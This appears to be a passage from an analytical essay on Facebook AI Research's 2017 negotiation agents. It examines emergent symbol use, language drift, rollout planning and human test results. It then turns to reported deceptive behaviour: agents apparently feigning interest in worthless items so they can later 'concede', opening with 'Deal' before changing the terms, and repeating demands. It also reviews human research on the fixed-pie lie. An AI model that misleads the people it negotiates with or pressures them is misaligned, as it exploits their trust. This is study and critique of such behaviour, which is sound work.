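Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues came closer to FAIR's situation in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018). They adapted FAIR's game to use peppers, cherries and strawberries, and trained agents from scratch, with no human dialogues. Each turn, an agent could send a string of arbitrary symbols, and it made a formal proposal for dividing the items. The other agent could accept the latest proposal, which then determined the scores. In one condition the proposals were hidden, so the agents could communicate only through the symbols.

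Cao and colleagues compared selfish agents, each rewarded for its own score, with "prosocial" agents, both rewarded for the combined score. To find out what the symbols conveyed, they trained separate classifiers on the messages and the pool to predict the agents' private values and the accepted split. The table gives the share of individual numbers that these classifiers got right.

| Input to the classifier | First agent's values | Second agent's values | Accepted split | Accepted split, without the messages |
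| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish agents' games | 21% | 25% | 94% | 94% |
| Prosocial agents' games | 26% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Blank messages and pool | 20% | 20% | 17% | – |

The selfish agents' messages contained almost no information about their values. The classifier predicted the accepted split with 94% accuracy, but it did just as well without the messages, because these agents proposed taking everything on every turn. Most of their messages were one symbol repeated, whatever the items were. When the agents could communicate only through these messages, they obtained 75% of the highest possible combined score, compared with 77% when they could not communicate.

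The prosocial agents did use the channel. The second agent's messages revealed most of its values, and the first agent used this information to choose a split. Together they obtained 99% of the highest possible combined score, compared with 95% without communication.

Cao and colleagues concluded that the agents needed a common interest before they would give the symbols a meaning. This agrees with older work in game theory on "cheap talk", messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that commit nobody to anything. The further the parties' interests diverge, the less reason they have to believe such messages. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions a similar failure among self-interested agents in another kind of game.

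Alice and Bob were selfish in this sense, and Alice's repeated "to me" closely resembles a single repeated symbol. But the comparison is limited because FAIR's agents started from English, whose words already affected their partner. They also had no separate channel for proposals, so their text had to influence the outcome in some way. Repetition alone doesn't prove that a message is empty. In one game that Cao and colleagues print, the prosocial agent, whose messages are informative, sends the symbols 6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4.

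Even a clear connection between messages and behaviour can be misleading. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, including Yann Dauphin of the FAIR negotiation paper, distinguish two requirements for communication in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). In "positive signalling", a message depends on what its sender knows or is about to do, and in "positive listening", the message changes what the receiver does.

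Lowe and colleagues trained agents on small games in which each could send a symbol before both chose an action. The symbols appeared to indicate the sender's next move. The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the senders' symbols could not help either agent. These symbols still predicted the senders' moves about as well, scoring 0.198 on a measure of that link, compared with 0.202 in the ordinary games.

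The symbol and the move were related by accident, because the network produced both from the same set of internal features. When the researchers gave each its own network, the score fell to 0.028. They also changed the messages in finished games, and this made practically no difference to the receiver's response in 89% to almost 100% of games, depending on the size of the game.

Researchers would need to apply both parts of this test to FAIR's agents. The agents' networks used the same parameters for nearly everything, so a match between Alice's strings and Alice's values could be the same kind of accident. A nonsense string can also have a large effect on the receiver, by making an unprepared partner accept a bad deal, without depending on anything the sender knows.

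A fair test of Alice and Bob would therefore need thousands of their conversations, with the pools and values for each. One could train a classifier to predict Alice's values from her messages, as Cao and colleagues did, then swap in messages she had written in other negotiations to see whether Bob's replies and the final deals changed as expected. Messages from other negotiations are better than blank ones because Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on unfamiliar input even when the missing message held no useful information. Repeating the test on new pools, following Kottur and colleagues, would show whether the agents had a reusable code or had memorised responses.

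Having Alice and Bob trade places would also help. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, treats consistent use across roles as a sign of a common language. Using words differently as sender and as receiver suggests separate codes that work only in particular conditions. In the transcript, Alice writes only about balls and Bob never mentions them. They may have had different codes, or they may just have valued different things.

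FAIR's paper and Lewis's slides report no tests of this kind on the strings. The transcript is good evidence that the agents stopped writing English, but very weak evidence that they were using another language.

### The drift that remained

The agents that FAIR went on to evaluate had both safeguards, and their language changed much less. Lewis and colleagues measured the change with perplexity on human messages from the test set. Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words people actually typed. It rose by about 7%, from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, which means that the probability given to each word fell on average from roughly 18% to 17%.

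A second measure moved slightly in the other direction. Lewis and colleagues had each model rank 2,083 different human messages by how likely they were at a given point in a conversation, and recorded the position of the one the person had actually sent. A lower number is more human-like, and the average position fell from 521.8 before reinforcement learning to 517.6 after it.

Lewis and colleagues point out that higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse English, because it may also reflect different decisions about what to say. If people often wrote "deal" where the trained agent had learned to hold out for another hat, the agent would give that reply a lower probability, and its perplexity would rise even if its sentences were all grammatical.

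## Planning by simulated conversation, and the test results

Lewis and colleagues also developed a method for choosing the agent's next message that, unlike reinforcement learning, does not change the agent's network. The agent drafts several messages, simulates the rest of the conversation after each one, and sends the draft that led to the best scores. They called these simulations "dialogue rollouts".

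Programs that play board games already planned in a similar way, and the paper mentions the Go program AlphaGo as a forerunner. According to Facebook's announcement, nobody had applied the idea to language, because a speaker has many more options than a player choosing a move. FAIR therefore had the agent consider only a few messages at a time.

### Ten drafts and fifty endings

Each time it has to write a message, the agent goes through these steps:

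1. It samples 10 candidate messages from its own language model.
2. For each candidate, it simulates five endings. The model writes the partner's reply, then the agent's next message, and so on until one side declares a deal.
3. For each ending, the deal classifier picks the most likely legal split, and the program counts the points this split would give the agent.
4. The program multiplies those points by the probability that the classifier assigned to the split.
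5. It averages the five results for each candidate and sends the candidate with the highest average.

As a formula, the estimated value of a message is:

value = (1/5) × Σ r(d) × p(d, given the simulated conversation)

The sum is over the five endings. For each ending, d is the split the classifier picked, r(d) is the agent's score for that split, and p is its probability.

The agent multiplies a deal's points by its probability because both players score zero if they enter different splits. The classifier gives one split a probability close to 1 when a simulated conversation ends clearly, but spreads the probability over several splits when the ending is muddled. A deal worth 8 points with a probability of 0.5 counts as only 4. The probability is a rough estimate of the chance that the two entries will match, since it reflects only the confidence of the agent's own classifier.

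Rollouts directly counter the imitation model's habit of agreeing too easily. If the model has a 56% chance of starting its reply with "deal", as in the earlier example, all ten independent drafts will start that way only about 0.3% of the time, so the agent can nearly always compare accepting with at least one alternative. But a message that the model would write 5% of the time will be missing from all ten drafts about 60% of the time. The ten drafts may also make the same offer in different words, a weakness that Yarats and Lewis later tried to fix.

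### A worked example

This example takes its pool and values from the scenario with three books, two hats and one ball. The other numbers are invented. The agent values each book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and the ball at 1. The partner has just offered the agent one hat and the ball, worth 4 points. The table shows three of the ten drafts.

| Draft | Points × probability in the five endings | Average |
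| --- | --- | --- |
| "deal" | 4 × 0.95 in all five | 3.8 |
| "i need both hats" | 7 × 0.9, 7 × 0.9, 6 × 0.9, 4 × 0.8, 7 × 0.4 | 4.8 |
| "i will take the books and hats" | 9 × 0.9 in three, 4 × 0.8 in two | 6.1 |

The agent sends the third draft because the simulated partner gave in to it in three of the five conversations. In the other two, the agent accepted the original offer.

Now suppose a real person would accept this demand in one negotiation out of five, hold firm until the agent backed down in another, and walk away in the other three. The agent would then average (9 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 2.6 points, less than the 4 it could have had by accepting. So the method works only as well as the simulated partner predicts the real one.

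### The partner in the simulation

The agent simulates its partner with its own model, which can write both sides' lines. The model's predictions depend on the conversation so far, but it does not separately estimate who the partner is or what the partner wants. In its announcement, Facebook wrote of chatbots that build "mental models of their interlocutors", which is a generous description of this method.

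Zhang, Liao and colleagues made the same criticism in *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness* (2020). They argued that the agent's estimates become unreliable when its partner behaves in an unfamiliar way, because the agent uses its own model to predict how the conversation will go.

The model's predictions are also biased toward agreement. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that about 80% of the human dialogues ended in a deal, so a model that imitates them tends to agree however bad the terms are. In one negotiation they print, the hat is worth 7 points to the imitation model, each of three balls is worth 1 and the books are worth nothing. The model says "deal" to a partner who wants the hat and all the balls, so it scores zero.

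The published algorithm also doesn't clearly account for a partner walking away. Each simulated conversation runs until one side declares a deal, and the classifier must then choose a legal split. An angry exchange may lower the probability of that split, but no conversation is scored as zero because the partner left. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated partner, in both rollouts and reinforcement learning, did not capture people's willingness to walk away.

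### Four agents, two kinds of opponent

FAIR compared four agents: the imitation model alone, the same model trained further with reinforcement learning (RL), the imitation model with planning ("rollouts"), and one that used both methods ("RL plus rollouts"). Each negotiated with the imitation model and with people on Mechanical Turk, in scenarios that FAIR had kept out of training.

The tests used four measures. The main score is the average number of points per negotiation, counting each failure as zero. The score when agreed is the same average without the failures. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations in which both sides entered the same split, and the Pareto rate is the share of those deals that were Pareto optimal.

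The first measure matters most for judging an agent, because it is what the players were supposed to maximise. The score when agreed can make an agent look better than it is, because one that insists on 9 points and usually gets nothing will still have a high average over its few deals.

### Against the imitation model

The results against the imitation model were what FAIR had hoped for. In this table, the agent's score comes first and its opponent's second.

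| Agent | Score | Score when agreed | Agreement | Pareto optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 5.4 v. 5.5 | 6.2 v. 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| RL | 7.1 v. 4.2 | 7.9 v. 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 v. 5.1 | 7.9 v. 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| RL plus rollouts | 8.3 v. 4.2 | 8.8 v. 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

RL raised the agent's score by 1.7 points and lowered the opponent's by 1.3, so most of the agent's gain was matched by the opponent's loss. Rollouts raised the agent's score by 1.9 points and lowered the opponent's by only 0.4. Most of that gain came from better deals and fewer failures.

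The agents also reached more agreements as they became more demanding, which is unusual in a negotiation but makes sense against an opponent that gives in when pushed. The RL agent had practised against this same opponent, and the rollouts simulated it, so these were the easiest conditions for both methods.

### Against people

The results with people were quite different. The last column is the sum of the two sides' average scores, and the bottom row shows the figures for pairs of people in FAIR's original collection.

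| Agent | Score | Score when agreed | Agreement | Pareto optimal | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 4.7 v. 5.8 | 6.2 v. 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% | 10.5 |
| RL | 4.3 v. 5.0 | 6.4 v. 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% | 9.3 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 v. 5.4 | 7.1 v. 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 10.6 |
| RL plus rollouts | 4.6 v. 4.2 | 8.0 v. 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% | 8.8 |
| Two people | 6.0 each | about 7.5 each | 80.1% | 76.9% | 12.0 |

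RL plus rollouts was the only agent that outscored its human partners, averaging 4.6 points to their 4.2. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of its negotiations, and its average was slightly below the plain imitation model's 4.7. It came out ahead because its partners averaged 1.6 points less than the people who negotiated with the imitation model.

Against people, the plain rollouts agent had the highest score of its own, 5.2. When it reached a deal, it scored almost a point more than the imitation model did, and it reached only slightly fewer deals. The two sides' combined score hardly changed, so the agent's gain came mostly from points its partner lost.

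RL on its own scored lowest, at 4.3 points. Its deals with people were worth only 0.2 points more than the imitation model's, compared with 1.7 points more when it negotiated against the imitation model. Its agreement rate with people was also nine percentage points lower than the imitation model's. So almost all of its gains from training depended on a partner that conceded.

RL plus rollouts and its partners scored a combined 8.8 points per negotiation, while two people scored 12.0. The human figure is uncertain because later groups of workers got different results. He et al. measured 5.5 and 5.3 points for the two sides in human pairs, or 10.8 together, and Yarats and Lewis measured 6.64 per person, or about 13.3 together. Plain rollouts and the imitation model came close to the lowest of these human totals, but RL plus rollouts fell short of all three.

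The shortfall comes from failed negotiations. When RL plus rollouts made a deal, the two sides together scored 15.1 points, about as many as two people who reached a deal, assuming that the human average of 6.0 counts failures as zero. Liao and colleagues calculated that perfect play in their version of the game would give a pair 15 points on average. The agents' 15.1 is less impressive than it sounds, because successful negotiations probably include a larger share of the easier scenarios, in which the two players wanted different things.

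The high Pareto rate of 82.4% also needs careful interpretation, because hard bargaining can raise it without any skill at finding trades that suit both sides. If an agent holds out until it gets every item it values and leaves its partner the rest, the deal is Pareto optimal, since any change that helped the partner would take away something the agent values.

The paper doesn't report the number of negotiations with people or any margins of error. Chawla and colleagues later tested similar agents, each with about 100 people, and the agents' average scores had standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. If FAIR's tests were about that size, a lead of 4.6 to 4.2 could easily be due to chance. The drop in agreement from 76.5% to 57.2% would be about three standard errors, so chance would be a much less likely explanation.

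### The claims of success

In the paper's introduction, Lewis and colleagues wrote that, for the first time, agents trained with RL had outperformed their imitation-trained counterparts in negotiations with people. On the main score, this is wrong for both possible comparisons. RL scored 4.3 and the imitation model scored 4.7, while RL plus rollouts scored 4.6 and rollouts alone scored 5.2. The claim does hold if one counts only negotiations that ended in agreement, or if one subtracts the partner's score from the agent's.

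Lewis's talk slides subtract the partner's score from the agent's, which gives −1.1 for imitation, −0.7 for RL, −0.2 for rollouts and +0.4 for RL plus rollouts. By this measure, each method looks like an improvement. But the measure rewards an agent as much for lowering its partner's score as for raising its own, and neither the players' instructions nor the RL reward made lowering the partner's score a goal.

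The paper also compares the best agents with human pairs and reports that the agents had "a higher agreement rate, better scores, and similar Pareto efficiency". The agents' figures come from negotiations against the imitation model, which conceded easily, whereas both people in a human pair were bargaining for themselves. Against people, the agents using RL plus rollouts had a lower agreement rate and a lower score than human pairs.

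The paper's more general claim that reasoning about goals beats imitation in dialogues with people is true of plain rollouts. Its claim that rollouts scored about as well as their human partners is also fair, since rollouts scored 5.2 and the people scored 5.4.

Facebook made a stronger claim in its announcement, calling RL plus rollouts FAIR's best agent and writing that its performance "matched that of human negotiators". This is true in the narrow sense that the agent and its partners got similar scores in the same negotiations, but that was partly because both got zero so often, whereas two people negotiating with each other averaged 6.0. Facebook also wrote that the agent got better deals about as often as worse ones, which nobody can check from the published averages.

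It also said that people sometimes walk away but that the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". But 42.8% of the agent's negotiations with people ended without an agreement, so perhaps this meant only that the agent doesn't give up.

### Repeated demands and walkouts

Negotiations between people and the RL plus rollouts agent lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that the RL plus rollouts agent was slower to accept offers and bargained harder.

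Sometimes this stubbornness worked well for both sides. In one example from the paper, the agent valued the book at 6 points, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. It asked for the book and hat and offered the balls. The person refused and wanted the book, but the agent reworded the same proposal, and the person accepted the three balls, which gave them 6 points. The agent got 10, and their total of 16 was the highest possible for that scenario.

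The agent could also compromise. In another printed example, it first asked for the books, but the person wanted all three and offered it everything else. The agent accepted and scored 7 points to the person's 6.

A dialogue in Lewis's slides shows the downside of the same tactic. The agent writes "I will take the balls and hat" four times. Its partner asks for two balls and the book, then asks whether the agent is reading the messages, and finally writes "No deal". The documentation for *end-to-end-negotiator*, the code Facebook AI Research published, includes a milder case, in which the agent asks for both balls and the book four times, in three different wordings, before it gives up one ball and settles for 7 points.

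The algorithm makes this behaviour likely. Before each message, the agent runs a new set of simulations, and it keeps choosing the same demand as long as the simulated partner tends to give in next time. Real people respond differently from the model, as He and colleagues saw directly. Their imitation model often agreed after a few turns of insistence, while people became annoyed with a partner that would not compromise.

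Yarats and Lewis later found that an agent trained by the 2017 method of mixing RL with human text repeated a message word for word in 12% of its dialogues. They called this tactic "extortion". The count excludes reworded demands, which Lewis and colleagues described as common among the goal-driven agents.

People often chose zero points rather than accept a poor deal. If FAIR paid them on the same terms as in the original data collection, they earned no less money by doing so.

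Negotiations also failed when the two sides entered different splits, and the paper doesn't separate these failures from walkouts. The imitation model, which accepted almost anything, still failed to reach a deal with people 23.5% of the time. Misunderstandings probably caused a good part of those failures, and they may have caused some of the failures of RL plus rollouts too.

### Later tests with people

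Other researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment. The table compares their results for agents built by FAIR's methods.

| Test | Agent | Agent v. person | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis and colleagues | RL | 4.3 v. 5.0 | 67.3% |
| He and colleagues | RL, without updates on human text | 2.9 v. 1.8 | 33% |
| Chawla and colleagues | RL | 5.6 v. 4.7 | 80.2% |
| Lewis and colleagues | RL plus rollouts | 4.6 v. 4.2 | 57.2% |
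| Zhang and colleagues | RL plus rollouts | 4.5 v. 5.2 | Not given |
| Lewis and colleagues | Rollouts | 5.2 v. 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Yarats and Lewis | Rollouts | 7.0 v. not given | Not given |

He and colleagues used FAIR's code but left out the continued training on human text. Their agent usually picked one offer, such as "i need the ball", and repeated it, and two thirds of its negotiations failed. It still outscored its partners, which again shows that outscoring a partner is weak evidence of good bargaining.

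Zhang and colleagues found that people beat RL plus rollouts, the opposite of FAIR's headline result. However, their figures may be unreliable. If both sides get zero whenever they fail to agree, the agent's averages imply an agreement rate of about 58% and the people's averages imply about 73%, but the two rates should be equal.

The most favourable result for planning comes from Yarats and Lewis, who ran 1,415 new dialogues across six models and a human comparison group. Their version of the rollout agent averaged 6.99 points against people, slightly more than the 6.64 that people averaged against each other. RL without rollouts also beat plain imitation this time, by 6.01 to 5.30. They had tuned these networks heavily, which may explain part of the improvement. Without agreement rates or the partners' scores, we can't tell whether the agents had become less stubborn.

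Chawla and colleagues tested the suspected cause of the stubbornness by changing the training partner. They first trained an RL agent against the usual imitation model, then trained a new agent, with the same selfish reward, against that RL agent. In this second stage, they ended any dialogue that reached 20 messages and gave both agents zero points, so holding out indefinitely no longer earned a reward.

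In negotiations with people, walkouts fell from 19.8% to 9.7%, and the combined score rose from 10.3 to 12.1. The people gained most, with their score rising from 4.7 to 6.2. The agent's score rose only from 5.6 to 5.9, and Chawla and colleagues found no significant differences in scores across all their agents. This is good evidence that training with an easy partner caused many of the failures, since the agent became easier to deal with even though its reward still didn't depend on the other side's score.

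Even a much larger language model did better against its practice partner than against people. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, by having it play many rounds of the game with itself and learn from its better results. Under the original scoring, the trained model reached a deal with a copy of itself in 96.4% of games but with people in only 76.5%. Human mistakes explain only part of the gap.

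### New sentences and unsuspecting partners

Facebook's announcement also said the agents produced new sentences when they needed to. The evidence is that a minority of the imitation model's messages in self-play did not match any in the training data. This is a modest achievement in a game with three kinds of item, because a sentence can count as new if it puts familiar words for items and numbers in a different order. One of Lewis's slides shows a livelier example from a real dialogue, which includes the reply "No deal doesn't work for me sorry".

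Planning made the agents' choices less human-like. In the paper's ranking test, the message a person had actually sent fell from an average position of 521.8 with the imitation model to 844.1 with rollouts and 859.8 with RL plus rollouts.

Rollouts don't change the network, so this shift can't be language drift. The agent drew its drafts from the same model of English as before but chose different ones. Messages could still be odd in context, and people were frustrated when an agent opened with "Deal" and then proposed other terms.

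FAIR told the people in its tests that their partner was another person, which had been true when it collected the original dialogues. Lewis and colleagues report that "few appeared to realize" they were negotiating with a machine. The announcement says most people did not realise it and concludes that the agents had learned to hold fluent conversations in this domain.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The paper doesn't report asking participants what they thought or counting those who became suspicious. People had been told what to expect, the conversations were short, and human players in this game also wrote little more than offers. Participants might have taken a bot that repeated a demand for a rude person.

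People do notice a difference between human and automated partners when asked. In a study by He He and colleagues, workers rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown "reasonable human behavior". Human partners averaged 4.6, an imitation model of FAIR's type averaged 3.8, and a version trained only for points averaged 1.7. The points-only version lacked FAIR's continued training on human text, so the agents in FAIR's own tests probably seemed more natural than it did.

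Yarats and Lewis asked only about language quality, and the gap was much smaller. People scored 3.85 and the rollout agent scored 3.43. The agents' English was good enough for this game. Their refusal to compromise was probably a clearer sign than their English that something was wrong, but the people in FAIR's tests had little reason to take it as evidence that they were negotiating with a machine.

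## The dialogues in which agents seemed to feign interest

Lewis and colleagues also reported a subtler tactic than repeating a demand, in which an agent asked for an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as if making a concession. They wrote that they had found "numerous cases" but printed only one. They did not report how many dialogues they had read, how many contained the tactic, or how often each of the four agents used it. In the paper's introduction they wrote only of "instances", and Facebook wrote in its announcement that "there were cases".

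A transcript and the two lists of values are enough to establish that an agent asked for a worthless item and then gave it up. Lewis and colleagues also wrote that the model feigned interest "so that it can later 'compromise'". That reason is much harder to establish, because an agent might ask for a worthless item even if a later compromise played no part in the choice.

### The printed example

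In the printed negotiation, a person and the RL plus rollouts agent divide four books, two hats and one ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and ball are worth nothing to it. To the person, each book is worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

The agent opens with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else." The person refuses, saying "the ball is not going to give me anything". The agent then writes "I need the hats and you can have the rest", and the person accepts.

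| Split | Agent | Person | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's opening: the person gets only the ball | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Agent's second proposal, and the deal: the person gets the books and the ball | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| One hat each, with the books and ball to the person | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Both of the agent's proposals give it the maximum score, but the second triples the person's share. Because the person can't see how much each item is worth to the agent, the agent appears to have given up four of the six items it valued.

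The agent never claims to value the books. It only proposes a split that includes them, and the one thing it says it needs, the hats, fits its values. Some researchers call misleading people with true statements "paltering", which *Artful Paltering* distinguishes from lying outright and from keeping quiet. Even that term fits loosely here, since a proposal is neither true nor false.

Only one statement in the dialogue contradicts the point values, and the person made it. The ball was worth 2 points to them, the same as a hat. They may have been bluffing or have meant that 2 points was hardly worth having.

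The agent did have enough information to work out that the books would make a good concession. Under the game's rules, the person had to value the books and the ball, because the agent didn't, and also the hats, because the two players had to value at least one item in common. Since the values were whole numbers and the full set of items was worth 10 points, each book had to be worth 1 point to the person, with either the hats and ball worth 2 each, or each hat worth 1 and the ball 4. Nothing in the paper indicates whether the network had inferred any of this, but a player who wanted to use the books as a bargaining chip would have known that they would work.

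It is less clear that the agent gained anything from its opening. The person might have accepted the second proposal if the agent had begun with it. The deal also produced the highest combined score possible, and the next best efficient split, with one hat each, would have left the agent with 5 points. So the opening helped only if the person would otherwise have insisted on a hat, which we can't determine from a single conversation.

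### Agents that gave worthless items away

In the paper's example of stubborn bargaining, which also ended 10 to 6, the same kind of agent used its first message to offer three balls that were worthless to it. It therefore did as well by giving away worthless items at once as by asking for them first.

Yarats and Lewis print another dialogue, in which both agents use rollouts and each has one type of item that is worth nothing to it. The first agent immediately offers its four balls and later writes "The balls are worthless". The second never asks for the book, which is worth nothing to it. They finish with 9 and 10 points.

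In the dialogues printed in the two papers, four agents negotiated over an item that was worth nothing to them, and only one asked for it. The researchers picked these dialogues to illustrate particular points, so we can't use them to estimate how common the tactic was. But they are enough to show that planning with rollouts didn't always lead an agent to hide what it wanted.

Lewis gave a second example of the tactic in the talk slides, under the heading "Models apparently deliberately deceptive". In its three messages, one party "would need the book and 3 hats", one "would like the ball and two hats", and one begins the last message with "That would work for me" and then claims the ball and one hat. Beside the messages are three values, two of 0 points and one of 10.

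If those values belong to one party, the hats must be worthless to it. The whole pool is worth 10 points, so one item accounts for all of its value, and that item can't be a hat because the messages mention three. Each message asks for at least one hat, so that party asked for something it didn't need. But the text of the slide doesn't identify the speakers, the item worth 10 points or the final deal, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the hats as a concession.

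### Why a false concession works on people

People were using this tactic long before FAIR built its agents. Harvard's Program on Negotiation gives an example from 1989 in *Unethical Negotiation Tactics*. Sony was buying Columbia Pictures and wanted the producers Jon Peters and Peter Guber to run its film division. The producers needed time to get out of a contract with Warner Brothers. They raised two other issues that they didn't care about, argued over all three through the night, and by morning "conceded" the two false ones in return for more time. Sony gave them a month. Negotiation teachers call this tactic a red herring, and it often succeeds because it makes the negotiator look flexible.

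*A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) studied a closely related tactic in the laboratory. The negotiations included a "common-value issue", on which both parties wanted the same outcome but might not realise it. A negotiator who noticed this could pretend to want the opposite, then concede in exchange for something else. Participants misrepresented their interests in this way in 28% of negotiations, and doing so led to favourable outcomes. They did it more when they cared mainly about their own result, and less when both parties had recognised that they wanted the same thing.

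The four books in FAIR's example are nearly a common-value issue. The person wanted them and the agent had no use for them, so the two had no real conflict over them.

Feigning interest works partly because people misjudge what the other side wants. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) drew on earlier findings that negotiators tend to assume the other party's interests directly oppose their own, which researchers call the fixed-pie bias. People also care about fairness, and they judge it by what they think each side is getting.

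Gratch and colleagues illustrate this with three apples and three oranges. A man values every piece of fruit at $5, while a woman values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, a fair split gives her two apples and him the rest, worth $20 to each. But suppose she claims to like all the fruit equally. He will then think it fair for her to take the three apples and leave him the three oranges. He gets $15, which he believes is half, and she gets $30.

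In the "fixed-pie lie", a negotiator pretends to have the same preferences as the other person. Simulations with five issues covered all 14,400 combinations of the two parties' rankings. A liar who knew the other side's preferences never did worse than an honest negotiator. When the liar had to discover those preferences by asking questions, honesty sometimes did better.

They also tested the lie on 75 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, imagined being one of the parties, and decided whether to accept the other side's offer, but didn't negotiate. The offer was always the same, but the other side's stated preferences varied.

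| What the other side said about its preferences | Accepted the offer | Fairness, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsely claimed to want the same things | 88% | 3.73 |
| Described its preferences honestly | 58% | 2.81 |
| Gave no information | 56% | 3.04 |

People who read the honest version could tell that the other side was keeping most of the benefit, and many refused. Those who read the lie thought they were getting half. Each group had only about 25 people, but the difference between 88% and 58% was statistically significant. Participants trusted the liar about as much as the honest negotiator.

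Later work found the same advantage in real negotiations. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch studied a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and confirmed that dishonest negotiators won in the way the theory predicted while seeming fair. In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017) programmed an agent to tell people the lie. It won more points and still appeared fair and honest. However, a second study tested how far such agents could push and found that they left their opponents unhappy.

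This research makes it plausible that feigned interest could have helped FAIR's agents. However, the liars in these experiments made false statements about their preferences, while FAIR's agent only made a greedy proposal and dropped it after one refusal. Gratch and colleagues also describe a simple defence against such lies, offering the reverse of the deal. In FAIR's example, the person could have offered the agent all four books and kept everything else. A party that really wanted the books might have been tempted, but this agent would have scored zero by accepting.

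### What could have produced the behaviour

Facebook wrote that its researchers had not programmed the tactic and that the bot had "discovered" it while pursuing its goals. In an email that Templeton quoted in *Facebook Let Its A.I. Negotiate, and the Lying Started Right Away* (2017), Lewis similarly credited the agents' ability to "learn from experience and plan ahead". But Quartz reported at the time that Facebook wasn't sure whether the system had learned the tactic from the human negotiators or found it by accident (reposted by the website Stare Into the Lights My Pretties as *Facebook built an AI system that learned to lie*).

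The agents all began by imitating human negotiators, so they could have learned to feign interest from them. Lewis and colleagues wrote that people in the training data were "generally honest", but they gave no count, and data from generally honest people can still include many examples of the tactic. If only 5% of the 5,808 dialogues contained a feigned interest, the network would have seen about 290 of them. At least one person in the data opened by claiming to love reading when the books were worth nothing to them, and Facebook described the tactic as one that "people use regularly".

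The network could also have copied people badly. A negotiator who values most of the pool would naturally say "everything else". A small network that had learned to use the phrase often might use it even when most of the pool was worthless to it.

If an agent asked for everything, gave up the part it didn't value and scored 10, reinforcement learning would have made the opening demand more likely. But the discount would have weakened this effect, because in a conversation as long as the printed one, the words of the opening demand would have received roughly 15% to 25% of the credit given to the last word.

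The practice partner also gave the agent little reason to learn this tactic, because it conceded so readily that the agent often didn't need to concede anything. An agent for which only the hats have value scores 10 whether or not it also gets the books. RL therefore encouraged greedier bargaining, but it would favour asking for worthless items only if this improved the agent's chances of getting the valuable ones.

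**Selection by rollouts.** Planning offers a more direct route. Suppose the simulated partner refuses the first proposal in three endings out of five, whatever it is, and accepts the second. An agent that opens by asking only for the hats has to fall back to one hat in those three endings, so it averages (10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 7 points. An agent that opens by asking for the books as well can fall back to the two hats, and it averages 10. The rollouts would then favour the greedy opening precisely because it leaves something to concede. (These numbers are invented and leave out the probability that the program attaches to each deal.)

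This is the best case for FAIR's interpretation, and it doesn't require the agent to represent what the person believes. But if the simulated partner immediately accepts either opening, the two openings score about the same, and chance differences between a few simulations decide which one the agent sends. The transcript would look the same in both cases.

Rollouts can also only select from messages the underlying model generates. Lewis and colleagues expected deceptive messages to have a low probability under the model but a high reward. However, a very improbable message would rarely be among the agent's ten drafts. If the agents really feigned interest in numerous cases, the model probably generated such openings fairly often, either because people used them or because RL had made them more likely.

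The agent may simply have opened high. Asking for an item that has no value to it does no harm unless the request provokes a refusal, and a negotiator who has to retreat from a high opening will give up the least valuable items first. Together, these two habits produce the whole pattern in the printed example without any plan to use the books as a concession.

The American Management Association's *The 5 Most Common Negotiation Tactics and How to Counter Them* lists extreme opening offers and pretending that an issue is important (the "bogey") as separate tactics. In a 2015 survey, extreme opening offers ranked first with 29% and the bogey second with 17%. The agent's request for everything but the ball fits the first tactic at least as well as the second.

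A high opening offer can also get a negotiator a better deal without misleading anyone about particular items. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that recent language models inferred their partners' preferences accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Similarly, O'Connor and Carnevale found that how high negotiators set their goals was a better predictor of their success than how accurately they read the other side.

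Indifference is the simplest explanation for the printed dialogue, though other causes could easily have contributed: human examples could have supplied the phrase, reinforcement learning could have made large opening demands more common, and the agent could have chosen one using rollouts. Finding many more such dialogues wouldn't rule out indifference, because agents that habitually opened with large demands would produce many too.

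### Opening with "Deal" and then changing the terms

Another behaviour may be better evidence of a misleading tactic, although Lewis and colleagues classed it as a language error. The agent using RL and rollouts sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposed different terms. In an example from Yarats and Lewis, an agent is offered two hats and replies "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats".

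In the human dialogues, a message that begins with "I agree" often comes at the end, and the partner rarely keeps negotiating after it. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents exploited this pattern. In a simulation, the partner is likely to stop negotiating after "Okay deal". The deal classifier then probably uses the most recent terms, three hats, so the false agreement scores higher on average than a plain request for three hats, which the simulated partner would be more likely to refuse.

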